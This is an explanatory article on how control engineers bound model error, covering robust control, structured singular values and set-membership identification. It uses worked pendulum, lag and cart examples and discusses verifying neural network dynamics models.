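# Bounding model uncertainty: what set-membership identification and robust control teach about neural network dynamics models

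## Why does a safety proof need a bound on the model's error?

Model uncertainty is the difference between a physical system and the mathematical model that engineers use to predict and control it. Every model of a real machine has some. Control theorists have two main ways of dealing with it. Set-membership identification, which dates from the late 1960s, computes the set of all models that could have produced the measurements. Robust control, which took shape around 1980, starts from one model, adds a stated allowance for its error, and looks for a controller that works for every system within that allowance. The subject matters again because engineers now train neural networks to model robots and drones, and want to prove properties of the machines themselves.

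A dynamics model takes a system's present state and input and gives either the next state or the state's rate of change. For a pendulum with a motor at its hinge, the state is the angle and angular velocity, and the input is the motor's torque. The rate-of-change form is written x′ = f(x, u), where x is the state, u is the input, and x′ is the state's rate of change. For a pendulum, f comes from textbook physics. When f is hard to derive from physics, engineers may fit a neural network to data instead. A model in which a network gives the state's rate of change is called a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation). The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) covers neural ODEs and plainer networks, and cautions that the opacity of neural networks makes guarantees harder to obtain once a controller acts on the system.

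A controller is a rule π that picks the input from the state, u = π(x). Applying it to the system closes the loop, because each input changes the state and the new state determines the next input. The closed-loop system, x′ = f(x, π(x)), has no free input.

A model's reachable set at a given time consists of all the states or outputs it can reach then, from a given set of starting states and under its stated uncertainties. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the safety check as testing whether any reachable set overlaps an unsafe region that engineers define.

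Nobody can compute exact reachable sets for most nonlinear models. The usual solution is to compute a larger set that certainly contains the exact one, as the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains for software that bounds a network's output. If the larger set misses the unsafe region, so does the exact set inside it. A verification method is sound if whatever it declares safe is safe in the thing verified, and enlarging the sets keeps a method sound but causes some false alarms. Verification is still hard, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that, for a class of neural ODEs with only five state variables, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a discretised trajectory ever enters a given region. Limiting the number of steps makes the question decidable, but it remains NP-complete or harder, so no known method solves all cases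 efficiently.

All of that difficulty concerns the neural ODE. The machine has not come into it yet.

### A pendulum 5% too long

Take a weight of 1 kg on a light rod, standing upright, with a motor at the hinge to keep it there. The engineer believes that the rod is 1.00 m long. It is 1.05 m long. Write θ for the angle from upright in radians. Gravity tips the pendulum with a torque of 9.81 × length × sin θ, and the motor pushes back with 10θ + 2θ′, where the second term acts as a brake. In the engineer's model, then,

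θ″ = 9.81 sin θ − 10θ − 2θ′.

For every positive angle, sin θ is smaller than θ, so the motor's push is stronger than gravity's pull whenever the pendulum leans, and the brake only removes energy. A modelled pendulum released at rest within 0.1 rad of upright therefore never moves beyond 0.1 rad. If the unsafe region begins at 0.2 rad (about 11 degrees), this short argument proves that the model is safe for all time.

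Gravity's torque on the real rod is 10.30 sin θ, which exceeds the opposing torque of 10θ at small angles. Released at rest at 0.1 rad, the pendulum slowly leans further over, passes 0.2 rad after about six seconds, and comes to rest 24 degrees from upright, where the two torques balance.

The proof contained no mistake, but a 5% error in one number reversed the sign of a small difference between two large torques. Such differences are common in feedback loops. Newlin (1996), in *Model Validation, Control, and Computation*, a thesis on the computational side of robust control, warns that a system under feedback can be extremely sensitive to model mismatch, and that some mismatch is always present. A gain of 10 (the factor that multiplies θ in the motor's torque) is a poor choice, and with a gain of 20 both pendulums stay up. But the only reason to prefer 20 is a judgement about how wrong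 the model might be, which the model itself doesn't contain.

Suppose that the engineer replaces the formula with a neural ODE, trained on simulated swings of a 1.00 m pendulum until it matches them to many decimal places. A sound verifier then proves that no trajectory starting at rest within 0.1 rad ever reaches 0.2 rad. The theorem is true of the neural ODE, but the real pendulum still leans over. Training on records of the real pendulum would bring the network closer to it, but by an unknown amount in states that the records miss, and the proof has to hold in every state that the system might visit. Xu (2025), in *Learning Neural Koopman Operators with Dissipativity Guarantees*, similarly distinguishes building stability into a learned model from showing that the true, unknown system is stable. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts this more generally: "safety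 guarantees are always stated with respect to a model".

### What a bound on the error buys

If we have a guaranteed bound on how far the model and the real pendulum differ, we can check whether a safety proof for the model carries over to the pendulum. At 0.2 rad and at rest, the modelled pendulum accelerates towards upright at 0.05 rad/s², which is the slack in the proof. The real pendulum's acceleration differs from this by 0.09 rad/s² in the outward direction, so the error exceeds the slack and the conclusion does not carry over. With a gain of 20, the model's inward acceleration is 2.05 rad/s² and the difference is 0.28 rad/s², so the slack easily covers the error.

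The same comparison works without any formula for the true dynamics. *ConDR* (2026) trains a neural network to mark the states from which a system may end up in the unsafe region. A theorem in the paper requires slack of at least ε in the network's calculation at every state and time. If the mismatch between modelled and true dynamics, as it enters that calculation, never exceeds ε, the slack offsets it, and the marked region contains every state that is dangerous for the true system.

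Where the proof has no slack, the guarantee weakens by a computable amount. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) restates the result for a certificate φ, a function that is positive on states deemed safe. On the model, the controller keeps φ from falling faster than αφ, so φ never drops below zero. Let the true rate of change differ from the model's by at most γ, and let the slope of φ never exceed L. Then on the true system

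φ′ ≥ −αφ − Lγ,

and the set that the system cannot leave is no longer φ ≥ 0 but the larger set φ ≥ −Lγ/α. The engineer has to check that this larger set, too, keeps clear of the unsafe region. Halving γ halves the margin. Without a value for γ there is no margin to compute, and no guarantee.

The safety proof therefore depends on γ being a true bound on the model's error. In *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), the controller obeys a constraint tightened by the largest difference between the learned and true dynamics times the steepest slope of the certificate. The theorem then gives exponential decay on the true system. However, the paper acknowledges that both quantities are estimated from experiments rather than derived. The largest measured difference may be smaller than the true maximum. Because the estimated slope is about 600, any underestimate of the model's error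 makes the penalty too small by about 600 times that amount.

If the bound on the model's error is too small, the safety proof does not cover the real system, but a bound that is too large makes the controller guard against things that cannot happen. There may then be no controller that can be proved safe. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes this trade-off as inevitable, because no tractable model accounts for every aspect of a real system. The aim is a model whose reachable sets contain everything the real system can do. According to *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026), this property, called reachset conformance, is enough for safety specifications verified on the model to hold for the real system.

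### Noise, wrong parameters and missing dynamics

A model's predictions can be wrong for different reasons. Noise, such as jitter in the angle sensor or a draught on the weight, varies from one run to the next. The engineer may describe it with a probability distribution or as unknown but bounded, which means assuming only its maximum size. A wrong parameter is a wrong number in a rule of the right form, such as 1.00 in place of 1.05. Missing dynamics are effects that no choice of numbers in the rule can reproduce. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) mentions friction, slip and flexing. If the pendulum's rod bends, the pendulum's motion depends on how far the rod is bent at that moment, and a network that receives only angle and angular velocity lacks that information, however large it is.

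More data does not remove all three kinds of error. *Connecting identification and robust control*, a 1991 plenary lecture by Gevers, splits the error of a fitted model into a noise-induced part, which shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, and a bias, which remains when the model's form is simpler than the system. Wrong parameters fall partly under the noise-induced part, since noise and a short record push the estimate away from its best value. His example has no noise, and its system is stable and second-order, meaning that its next output depends on its last two. He fits first-order models to the system's response to a single sine wave, using 1,000 samples for each model. Each model matches the system perfectly at the frequency of its own sine wave. A simple controller designed from the model fitted at 0.1 rad/s works on the system, but the same design method applied to the model fitted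 at 1 rad/s makes the system unstable.

Most methods for fitting models to data long treated every discrepancy as noise. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, explain why this fails for control: a linear model whose only uncertainty is additive noise cannot account for a loss of stability that the model itself does not predict. For example, suppose we replace sin θ with θ, which is accurate at small angles, and add any disturbance of up to 0.01 rad/s² to the engineer's pendulum model. Starting upright, the model drifts at most about 0.05 rad, however the disturbance varies over time. The real pendulum's extra 5 cm of rod makes it move away from upright after the first nudge, with no further disturbance.

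Smith and Doyle call the choice of uncertainty bounds a poorly posed problem, because an engineer who sees only inputs and outputs can attribute the leftover error entirely to noise or entirely to unknown dynamics. In practice, engineers run many experiments to try to separate the two.

### Two answers that did not fit together

The nominal model is the single best model before any allowance for its error. An uncertainty model combines a nominal model with explicit bounds on noise and model error, and it represents a set of possible systems. Set-membership identification and robust control construct their sets from opposite starting points.

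Set-membership identification starts with data. If the real pendulum hangs down and its small swings have a measured period of 2.056 s, with an error of at most 0.02 s, the standard formula for the period allows any length from 1.03 to 1.07 m. This range is the feasible set, which contains all the parameters that agree with the data and the prior assumptions. It excludes the nominal length of 1.00 m. Robust control starts with that nominal length and an allowance of, say, 10% either way, and the engineer looks for a controller that works for every rod in the range. Any gain above 10.8 works. For real machines, the allowance usually covers more than a parameter. It takes the form of a perturbation, an unknown piece of dynamics for which the engineer states only a maximum size.

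The data-driven line is the older one. *Recursive state estimation* (Schweppe, 1968) shows how to estimate the state of a linear system when only bounds on the magnitude or energy of the disturbances and measurement errors are known. The estimate is a set of states rather than a single best guess. *Recursive state estimation for a set-membership description of uncertainty* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) considers the set of all states compatible with the observations. By the time *Optimal Estimation theory for dynamic systems with set membership uncertainty* (Milanese and Vicino, 1991) reviewed the approach, it also covered model parameters, regression and time-series prediction, as an alternative to statistical estimation.

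According to *Robust and optimal control* (Doyle, 1996), robust control grew out of criticism in the mid to late 1970s that the dominant method of optimal control, LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian), did not directly address how much model error a controller could tolerate. In 1981, partly to emphasise uncertainty about the controlled system, George Zames introduced methods built on the H∞ norm, the largest factor by which a system can amplify the energy of its input. The search for controllers that keep this norm below a limit became a major research effort of the 1980s.

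Robust control design took the bounds on model error as given, but the people who fitted models to data had no way to supply them. They produced a nominal model and statistics about random noise, while robust design needed a hard limit on unknown dynamics. Gevers dates the sudden awareness of this problem to around 1988 and remarks that the two communities had hardly talked to each other until shortly before then. Smith and Doyle (1989), in *Model Invalidation*, began to address the mismatch by asking whether a given robust-control model, with its noise and perturbation, could have produced a given record of inputs and outputs.

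Gevers, Bombois and colleagues (2002), in *Model validation for control and controller validation*, describe a "huge gap" that became plain at a 1992 workshop in Santa Barbara. Control theorists responded with new methods for deriving from data a set that contains the true system, and turned to set-membership identification among others. Set-membership methods fit robust design awkwardly, because robust design starts from a nominal model and the sets these methods produce may not contain one. Gevers and colleagues also object that the methods' prior assumptions about the system and the noise are difficult to check, and that the methods are typically conservative. Because they prepare for the worst case, where statistical methods average the noise out, the resulting sets typically include behaviour that the real system cannot show.

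## How does robust control describe what a model leaves out?

A weakness in LQG control shaped the allowance that robust control adds to a nominal model. In an LQG controller, an estimator uses the model to estimate the state from noisy measurements, and a regulator multiplies that estimate by fixed gains. The gains minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort, averaged over random noise.

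If sensors could measure the whole state exactly, the regulator alone would tolerate a good deal of model error. With a single input, the loop stays stable as long as the input acts more than half as strongly as the model predicts, with no upper limit. It also tolerates an extra lag of up to 60 degrees. Engineers call these tolerances the gain margin and the phase margin. Whether the complete LQG controller also had guaranteed margins was an open question until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed by counterexample that it has none.

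The counterexample has two state variables, and the sensor measures only the first, with some noise:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w
x₂′ = x₂ + u + w

Here u is the input and w is a random disturbance. The designer picks q, the weight on deviations relative to control effort, and σ, the strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise. The optimal controller then depends on f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the input acts m times as strongly as the model assumes, the loop is unstable whenever m exceeds 1 + 1/(fd).

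With q and σ both at 10,000, the product fd is about 10,400, and an input 0.01% stronger than expected destabilises a controller that is optimal for its model. Since fd is always above 16, the upper margin is below 6.25% for every choice of q and σ. Raising q and σ shrinks the margin, although designers had often raised them as a rule of thumb for making a loop less sensitive.

According to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025), the counterexample prompted considerable research in the 1980s on how to restore the margins. The weakness still appears in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026), which builds a discrete-time version of Doyle's example. When the parameter σ in that version is close to zero, the loop multiplies some deviations by about 1 − √σ at each step, so they shrink more slowly as σ falls. At a factor of 1, the loop would not recover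 at all. A known remedy is to design for fictitious extra noise, but the resulting controller falls short of the best performance on the original objective, however much data the engineer collects.

In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026), every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin. Adding a limit on the H∞ norm to the LQG problem improved the margins.

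### Why more noise does not help

LQG represents uncertainty only as random noise, which can't account for a loss of stability like that of the pendulum with 5 cm of extra rod. If two runs of a linear model x′ = Ax + d start from different states but receive the same bounded disturbance d, the disturbance cancels in their difference e. This difference obeys e′ = Ae, so whether deviations die out depends on A alone. In a stable model, a larger d pushes the state proportionally further from equilibrium but can't make it grow without bound.

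In Doyle's example the model's error is (m − 1)u, and the controller computes u from the measurements. The error therefore grows with the state and also affects it, which in effect changes A, as the extra rod did. Doyle (1985), in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, treats such perturbations as entirely different from uncertain inputs, because they can destabilise a system whose nominal model is stable. To represent them, an uncertainty model needs an unknown component inside the loop that takes in one signal and returns another.

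### A set of systems around the nominal model

Robust control usually describes what a model leaves out by frequency. A stable linear system turns a sine wave into another of the same frequency, but changes its size and shifts it in time. At each frequency ω, one complex number describes both changes. Its magnitude is the amplification and its angle is the shift. Engineers write this number as P(jω), where P is the transfer function of the plant, the system under control. For example, the plant y′ = −y + u has P(s) = 1/(s + 1), where s stands for taking the rate of change and equals jω for a sine wave of frequency ω.

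Let P be the nominal plant and P̃ the true one. The two commonest uncertainty models are

additive: P̃ = P + WΔ
multiplicative: P̃ = (1 + WΔ)P.

The perturbation Δ can be any stable linear system with an H∞ norm of at most 1, so it does not amplify a sine wave of any frequency. The engineer chooses a fixed weight W, which sets how large the error may be at each frequency. In the multiplicative form, W = 0.2 means the true response can differ from the nominal one by up to 20% in any direction in the complex plane, so the possible values fill a disk. A weight above 1 means even the sign of the response is unknown. W usually rises with frequency, because most models describe slow motion better than fast.

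An engineer who can test the plant may measure its frequency response many times, fit P through the middle of the results and choose W to exceed the largest relative deviation at each frequency. W can also come from physical knowledge. If the model omits a delay between 0 and 0.1 s, the weight 0.21s/(0.1s + 1) is large enough to cover the error. At each frequency the possible delays trace only an arc inside the disk, so the disks also include many other plants. Engineers accept these extra plants because disks make the mathematics simple.

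### The small-gain test

Suppose that the controller C computes the input from the gap between a command r and the output y, so that u = C(r − y). Write L = PC for the product of plant and controller. Solving for the output of the nominal loop gives y = Tr, with

T = L/(1 + L).

T is the closed-loop response. It is close to 1 at frequencies where the output follows the command and falls towards 0 at frequencies too high for the loop to follow.

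A loop is on the edge of instability when a sine wave can travel round it and come back unchanged, with no command to drive it. That happens when 1 + P̃C = 0 at some frequency. For the multiplicative model, the left-hand side factors:

1 + (1 + WΔ)L = (1 + L)(1 + WΔT).

The first factor is never zero, because the nominal loop is stable. The second is zero only if WΔT = −1, and since Δ has magnitude at most 1, this can't happen when

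|W(jω) T(jω)| < 1 at every frequency ω.

As Δ grows gradually from zero to its full size, the loop starts out stable and never reaches the edge of stability, so it is still stable at the end. This is the small-gain test, a special case of a theorem by Irwin Sandberg and George Zames. The name comes from another way to picture the argument, in which a signal leaves Δ and passes through T and W on its way back. If the signal returns smaller each time, it dies out.

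Conversely, if |WT| reaches 1 at some frequency, the set contains a plant whose Δ has the angle that makes WΔT equal to −1, and the controller fails to stabilize that plant. The test is therefore exact for the whole set of disks. For the additive model, the same steps give the same test with C/(1 + L) in place of T.

The test limits how fast a controller can act. At frequencies where W is above 1, T has to be below 1, so the controller can't follow commands closely where the model is that poor.

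### Two neglected lags

Suppose the nominal plant is P = 1/(s + 1) and the controller multiplies the gap r − y between command and output by a constant gain k. The nominal loop obeys y′ = −(1 + k)y + kr, which is stable for every positive k. In the nominal loop, the output settles a fraction 1/(1 + k) short of a constant command, so a higher gain reduces the steady-state error.

The true plant has two further lags of 0.1 s each, perhaps in the motor and the sensor, which the model leaves out:

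P̃ = 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)²).

Since we know the true plant here, we can find the exact limit on k. The loop is on the edge of instability when (s + 1)(0.1s + 1)² + k = 0 for some s = jω. Multiplied out, this reads

0.01s³ + 0.21s² + 1.2s + 1 + k = 0.

Setting s = jω gives two equations, 1.2ω − 0.01ω³ = 0 from the imaginary part and 1 + k − 0.21ω² = 0 from the real part. The first gives ω² = 120, so ω ≈ 10.95 rad/s, and the second then gives k = 0.21 × 120 − 1 = 24.2. Above this gain, the loop's oscillations grow.

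For the small-gain test we need the relative error of the model,

E = P̃/P − 1 = 1/(0.1s + 1)² − 1,

and the closed-loop response T = k/(s + 1 + k). With x = 0.01ω², their magnitudes satisfy

|E|² = (x² + 4x)/(1 + x)² and |T|² = k²/((1 + k)² + 100x).

The first choice of weight is W = E, which matches the true error at each frequency. The test then requires |E||T| < 1 at every frequency. The product first reaches 1 at k = 24.17, near 10.7 rad/s, so the test gives the exact limit, 24.2, to one decimal. The test cannot give a higher limit than the true one because the true plant belongs to the set (it is the member with Δ = 1). Its limit is hardly any lower because the true error near 10.7 rad/s has almost the worst possible angle.

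Now suppose that the engineer knows only the peak of the error. |E|² is largest at x = 2, where it equals 12/9, so |E| peaks at 1.155, at 14.1 rad/s. A flat weight of W = 1.155 covers the error at every frequency. T is largest for constant commands, where it equals k/(1 + k), and the test becomes

1.155 × k/(1 + k) < 1,

which gives k < 6.5. The table compares the two weights at k = 24.2.

| Frequency (rad/s) | True error \|E\| | \|T\| | \|E\|\|T\| | 1.155\|T\| |
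|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.09 |
| 10.95 | 1.14 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 14.1 | 1.15 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The flat weight overstates the model's error most at low frequencies, where the model is nearly perfect. An error of 115% at zero frequency allows a plant whose steady response is −0.155 times the nominal one, so a constant push in one direction moves it slowly in the other. Feedback with a gain above 6.5 makes this plant unstable. Lags can't produce such a plant, since they don't change the steady response. But because the set contains it, the controller must keep it stable, which limits the gain to 6.5. The output then stops about 13% short of a constant command, whereas a gain near the true limit would leave it 4% short.

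### Several unknowns at once

A real machine has unknowns in several places, such as a motor, a sensor and a flexible joint. Robust control handles them by pulling every unknown out of the model and collecting them in one matrix Δ, with a block for each unknown along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Everything known stays in a second matrix M. Let w be the outside inputs, e the errors of interest, z the signals that enter the unknowns and v the signals that come out:

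z = M₁₁v + M₁₂w
e = M₂₁v + M₂₂w
v = Δz.

Eliminating z and v gives

e = [M₂₂ + M₂₁Δ(I − M₁₁Δ)⁻¹M₁₂]w,

where I is the identity matrix. Engineers call this a linear fractional model. If no Δ in the set makes I − M₁₁Δ lose its inverse at any frequency, the loop is stable for all of them. In the single-loop case above, M₁₁ is just −WT.

We could apply the small-gain test to the whole of M₁₁, using its largest singular value (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector) instead of a magnitude. That test is safe, but it allows Δ to have nonzero entries anywhere, including entries that link unknowns that aren't connected in the machine. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare call the condition "far from necessary" when Δ is block diagonal.

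Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982), in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*, introduced a measure that respects the zeros. The structured singular value μ is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest Δ, among those with the given block structure, for which I − MΔ has no inverse:

μ(M) = 1 / min{size of Δ : det(I − MΔ) = 0}.

The structured singular value μ is zero if no Δ with the allowed structure makes I − M₁₁Δ singular. The loop is stable for every Δ with that structure and size at most 1 exactly when μ(M₁₁(jω)) stays below 1 at all frequencies.

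An example with two unknowns shows the difference. Suppose the signal from the second unknown is amplified ten times before it reaches the first, and the signal from the first reaches the second at a tenth of its strength. Then z₁ = 10v₂ and z₂ = 0.1v₁, with v₁ = δ₁z₁ and v₂ = δ₂z₂. A signal that goes once round the loop is multiplied by 10 × δ₂ × 0.1 × δ₁ = δ₁δ₂. It can sustain itself only if δ₁δ₂ = 1, so at least one of the unknowns must have a size of 1 or more, and μ = 1.

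The largest singular value of the same matrix is 10, so the unstructured test guarantees stability only for perturbations smaller than 0.1. It allows for a perturbation that feeds a tenth of z₁ directly into v₂, which then returns to z₁ amplified ten times, but the machine has no such path. If the link from the first unknown to the second were missing, no pair δ₁, δ₂ of any size could cause instability, yet the unstructured test would still guarantee stability only below 0.1.

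Computing μ directly is hard because the search for the smallest destabilising Δ can get stuck at a larger one. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, explain the usual workaround of computing a lower and an upper bound on μ. The upper bound is the largest singular value, made as small as possible by changing units. If we measure both signals of the second unknown in units ten times smaller, δ₂ stays the same, but the factors 10 and 0.1 both become 1. The largest singular value then drops from 10 to 1, which is the value of μ in this example. A computer can search reliably for the best units because the problem is convex, so any local minimum is also the global one.

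Doyle reported in 1985 that this upper bound equals μ for up to three separate blocks. In extensive computation with complex perturbations, it had never exceeded μ by more than about 15%, but he had no proof that the gap is always this small. He also warned that the bound can be far larger than μ when there is more than one real parameter. This matters because masses and stiffnesses vary as real numbers, as Newlin points out, while a complex perturbation also lets them shift the timing of signals.

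The structured singular value also covers performance. Suppose that the engineer wants the amplification from w to e to stay below 1 for every plant in the set. By the small-gain argument, this is the same as asking that the loop remain stable when a fictitious unknown of size at most 1 feeds e back into w. So the engineer adds one more block to Δ and computes μ for the whole of M. Doyle calls this theorem "the real payoff" of using μ. For the single loop with multiplicative uncertainty it reduces to a simple condition,

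|W₁S| + |WT| < 1 at every frequency,

where S = 1 − T is the response from the command to the remaining gap, and W₁ states how small that gap has to be.

Designing a controller to make μ small is harder than computing μ for a given controller. Doyle describes a method that alternates between finding the best controller for fixed units and the best units for a fixed controller. Each step is solvable, but the method may not find the best combination of controller and units.

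### What the guarantee covers

All of these tests concern the set the engineer has chosen. If the true plant is in that set, the controller stabilises it. The mathematics doesn't show that the plant is in the set, and Smith and Doyle stress that the theory proves nothing about the stability or performance of the physical system. Experiments can rule out a set, but they can't establish that it contains the true plant.

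Suppose the engineer derives W from two lags of 0.1 s and sets k = 20, which passes the test. If the lags are really 0.2 s, the same calculation as before gives an exact limit of k = 14.4, so the machine is unstable.

The flat weight would have prevented this. The relative error from two equal lags peaks at 1.155 whatever their length, so the flat weight covers every such pair, and a gain below 6.5 is safe for all of them. If the lags are known to be 0.1 s, the flat weight rules out almost three quarters of the usable gain. When their length is unknown, though, 6.5 is close to the best that any test could allow, because the exact limit falls to its lowest value, k = 8, for lags of 1 s.

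## How does set-membership identification turn data into a set of models?

Set-membership identification requires the engineer to choose only the form of the model and a bound on the noise. The measurements then determine which models remain possible, and these make up the feasible set. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a survey, explains that the whole set is kept because it contains the real system. A property that holds for every member therefore also holds for the real system, even when noise makes it impossible to tell which member that is.

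### Each measurement cuts a strip

Take a cart whose speed changes once a second according to

x⁺ = ax + bu + w,

where x is the speed now, x⁺ the speed a second later, u a push and w noise of at most 0.1. The engineer doesn't know a, the fraction of its speed that the cart keeps, or b, the effect of the push. Each test gives values for x, u and x⁺, and since the noise can't exceed 0.1,

|x⁺ − ax − bu| ≤ 0.1.

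If we plot every pair (a, b) as a point in a plane, the pairs that satisfy this inequality lie between two parallel lines. The test rules out every pair outside that strip.

Suppose the engineer runs three tests. In the first, the cart starts at speed 1 without a push and has a speed of 0.85 a second later, so a lies between 0.75 and 0.95. In the second, it starts at rest, gets a push of 1 and reaches 0.45, so b lies between 0.35 and 0.55. In the third, it starts at speed 1, gets a push of −1 and slows to 0.35, so a − b lies between 0.25 and 0.45. The strips from the first two tests overlap in a square, and the third strip cuts off two opposite corners, leaving a hexagon that is the feasible set. I made up these measurements using a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, which lie inside the hexagon.

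The same construction works for any model that is linear in its parameters. Write θ for the list of n unknown parameters, r for the known quantities that multiply them (here x and u) and ε for the noise bound. Measurement k then gives

|yₖ − rₖ·θ| ≤ ε,

which is a slab between two parallel planes in n-dimensional space. The slab's thickness is 2ε/‖rₖ‖, so an experiment with larger signals cuts a thinner slab. The intersection of all the slabs is a polytope, a convex body with flat faces. A new measurement can remove points from it but never add any.

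The directions of the strips matter as much as their number. If the cart always runs under the controller u = −x, every test constrains only a − b, so all the strips are parallel and a and b remain individually unbounded no matter how much data we collect. To prove that the feasible set shrinks, *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes persistent excitation, meaning that the states and inputs keep exploring every direction.

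The strips also depend on knowing x and u exactly. If the speed sensor measures x with some error, the inequality multiplies that error by the unknown a. The strip gets wider as a grows, so its edges are no longer parallel.

### What the simpler shapes lose

An exact polytope can gain two faces with every measurement. In *An algorithm for bounded-error identification of nonlinear systems based on DC functions*, Bravo, Alamo and colleagues (2008) identify this growing complexity and the computing time it requires as the main drawbacks of exact methods. An engineer who needs only the largest and smallest possible values of a, or of any weighted sum of parameters, can find them without listing the faces by solving linear programs, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably even with many thousands of constraints. But the number of constraints still grows with the record, as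 Li and colleagues point out, and a controller that updates its model while it runs has limited time and memory. The usual solution is to replace the polytope with a simpler shape that contains it.

The simplest shape is a box, which gives a separate range for each parameter. The cart's hexagon touches all four sides of the square, so the smallest box around it is the square itself, which loses everything the third test revealed. The controller u = −x multiplies the cart's speed by a − b every second. This factor ranges from 0.25 to 0.45 in the hexagon, but from 0.20 to 0.60 in the box.

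An ellipsoid can tilt, so it can record that a and b rise and fall together. Norton, in *Connections and Differences between Covariance-Based and Bound-Based Information Fusion*, describes the method that Fogel and Huang published in 1982. The engineer keeps an ellipsoid that contains every parameter value still possible. Let E(θ) ≤ 1 be the inequality that describes it, and write the new strip as S(θ) ≤ 1, with S(θ) = (y − r·θ)²/ε². A point in both satisfies

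λE(θ) + (1 − λ)S(θ) ≤ 1

for any λ between 0 and 1, and this inequality describes another ellipsoid (unless λ = 0). Fogel and Huang found a formula for the λ that gives the smallest volume. The new ellipsoid replaces the old one, and the engineer can discard the measurement. However long the record, only a centre and one matrix need storing.

For the cart, we can start from the circle through the corners of the square and apply the third strip. The formula gives λ = 2/3, and the resulting ellipse has nearly twice the area of the hexagon.

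| Shape | Area | Range of a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Exact feasible set (hexagon) | 0.028 | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Smallest box | 0.040 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| Ellipse after the third test | 0.053 | 0.23 to 0.51 |

The ellipse is a better choice than the box for this controller, despite its larger area, because it is narrow in the direction that matters. It is too long in the other direction and allows a = 0.70, which the first test ruled out and even the circle excluded. Minimising the volume can stretch an ellipsoid along directions in which a measurement gives no information. These approximation errors also accumulate, since each update starts from the previous approximation rather than the exact set.

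Norton notes that the ellipsoid method is closely related to recursive least squares, the standard statistical method for updating an estimate with each new measurement. The ellipsoid's centre moves much as the least-squares estimate does, except that the ellipsoid method ignores any measurement whose prediction error is small enough.

Zonotopes are a compromise between boxes and general polytopes. A zonotope is what results from stretching, shearing and flattening a cube, possibly one with more dimensions than the parameter space:

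{c + Gξ : every |ξᵢ| ≤ 1}.

Here c is the centre, and the columns of G are the directions in which the set extends. Bravo, Alamo and Camacho use zonotopes for parameters that drift in *Bounded error identification of systems with time-varying parameters*. Between two measurements, the feasible set has to grow by the largest possible drift. A zonotope can represent the enlarged set exactly, because the sum of two zonotopes is a zonotope.

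Cutting a zonotope with a strip is harder. Gheorghe, Alanwar and Stoican (2026) explain in *Inclusion conditions for the Constrained Polynomial Zonotopic case* that ordinary zonotopes allow only a conservative intersection. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, but in the cart example the third strip cuts a larger triangle from one corner of the square than from the other, so no zonotope matches the hexagon. Constrained zonotopes, which add linear equations on the ξᵢ, represent intersections exactly, but their descriptions again grow with the number of measurements.

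Some recent controllers fix the directions of the polytope's faces in advance, so the number of faces never changes. *Robust adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes* (2026), which concerns controllers that repeatedly plan ahead with a nonlinear model, uses one linear program per face to move the face inwards as data arrive. With faces perpendicular to a, b and a − b, this method would reproduce the cart's hexagon exactly, but the engineer would have to know beforehand that a − b matters.

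All of these shapes contain the exact feasible set, so using one in its place can make a controller more cautious than necessary but, unlike an error in the noise bound, can't make a guarantee false.

### A noise bound that is 1% too small

In the simplest case, a sensor measures a constant θ directly, y = θ + w, and the engineer assumes that |w| never exceeds 0.1. Each measurement then restricts θ to the interval from y − 0.1 to y + 0.1. The intersection of 100 such intervals runs from the largest measurement minus 0.1 to the smallest measurement plus 0.1.

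Suppose first that the assumption is right and the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. The 100 noise values divide this 0.2-wide range into 101 gaps that average 0.2/101 in width. The feasible interval is as wide as the first and last gaps together, so its expected width is 0.4/101 ≈ 0.004 and its expected half-width is about 0.002. For comparison, the average of the 100 measurements has a standard error of 0.0058.

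The interval depends only on the two most extreme measurements, which makes it narrow but also fragile. Suppose the noise is actually uniform between −0.101 and 0.101, so the assumed bound is 1% too small. The interval contains θ only if none of the 100 noise values exceeds 0.1 in size. Each value stays within 0.1 with probability 100/101, so all of them do with probability (100/101)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. In the other 63% of runs, the interval excludes the true θ.

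The engineer notices only if the interval is empty, which happens when the largest and smallest noise values are more than 0.2 apart. Let q = 0.2/0.202 = 100/101 be the share of the true noise range that a window of width 0.2 covers. The interval is non-empty if one such window holds all 100 values, and this can happen in two ways:

- All the values lie in the top share q of the range. The probability is q¹⁰⁰.
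- The smallest value lies in the bottom share 1 − q, and the other 99 lie within one window's width above it. Any of the 100 measurements could be the smallest, so the probability is 100(1 − q)q⁹⁹.

Since 1 − q = 1/101, the factor 100(1 − q) equals q, and the second probability is also q¹⁰⁰. The interval is therefore non-empty with probability 2 × 0.37 = 0.74, and empty in only about 26% of runs. In 37% of runs, the engineer gets a narrow interval that looks normal but doesn't contain θ. A longer record would expose the mistake more often, since with 500 measurements the interval is empty in about 96% of runs.

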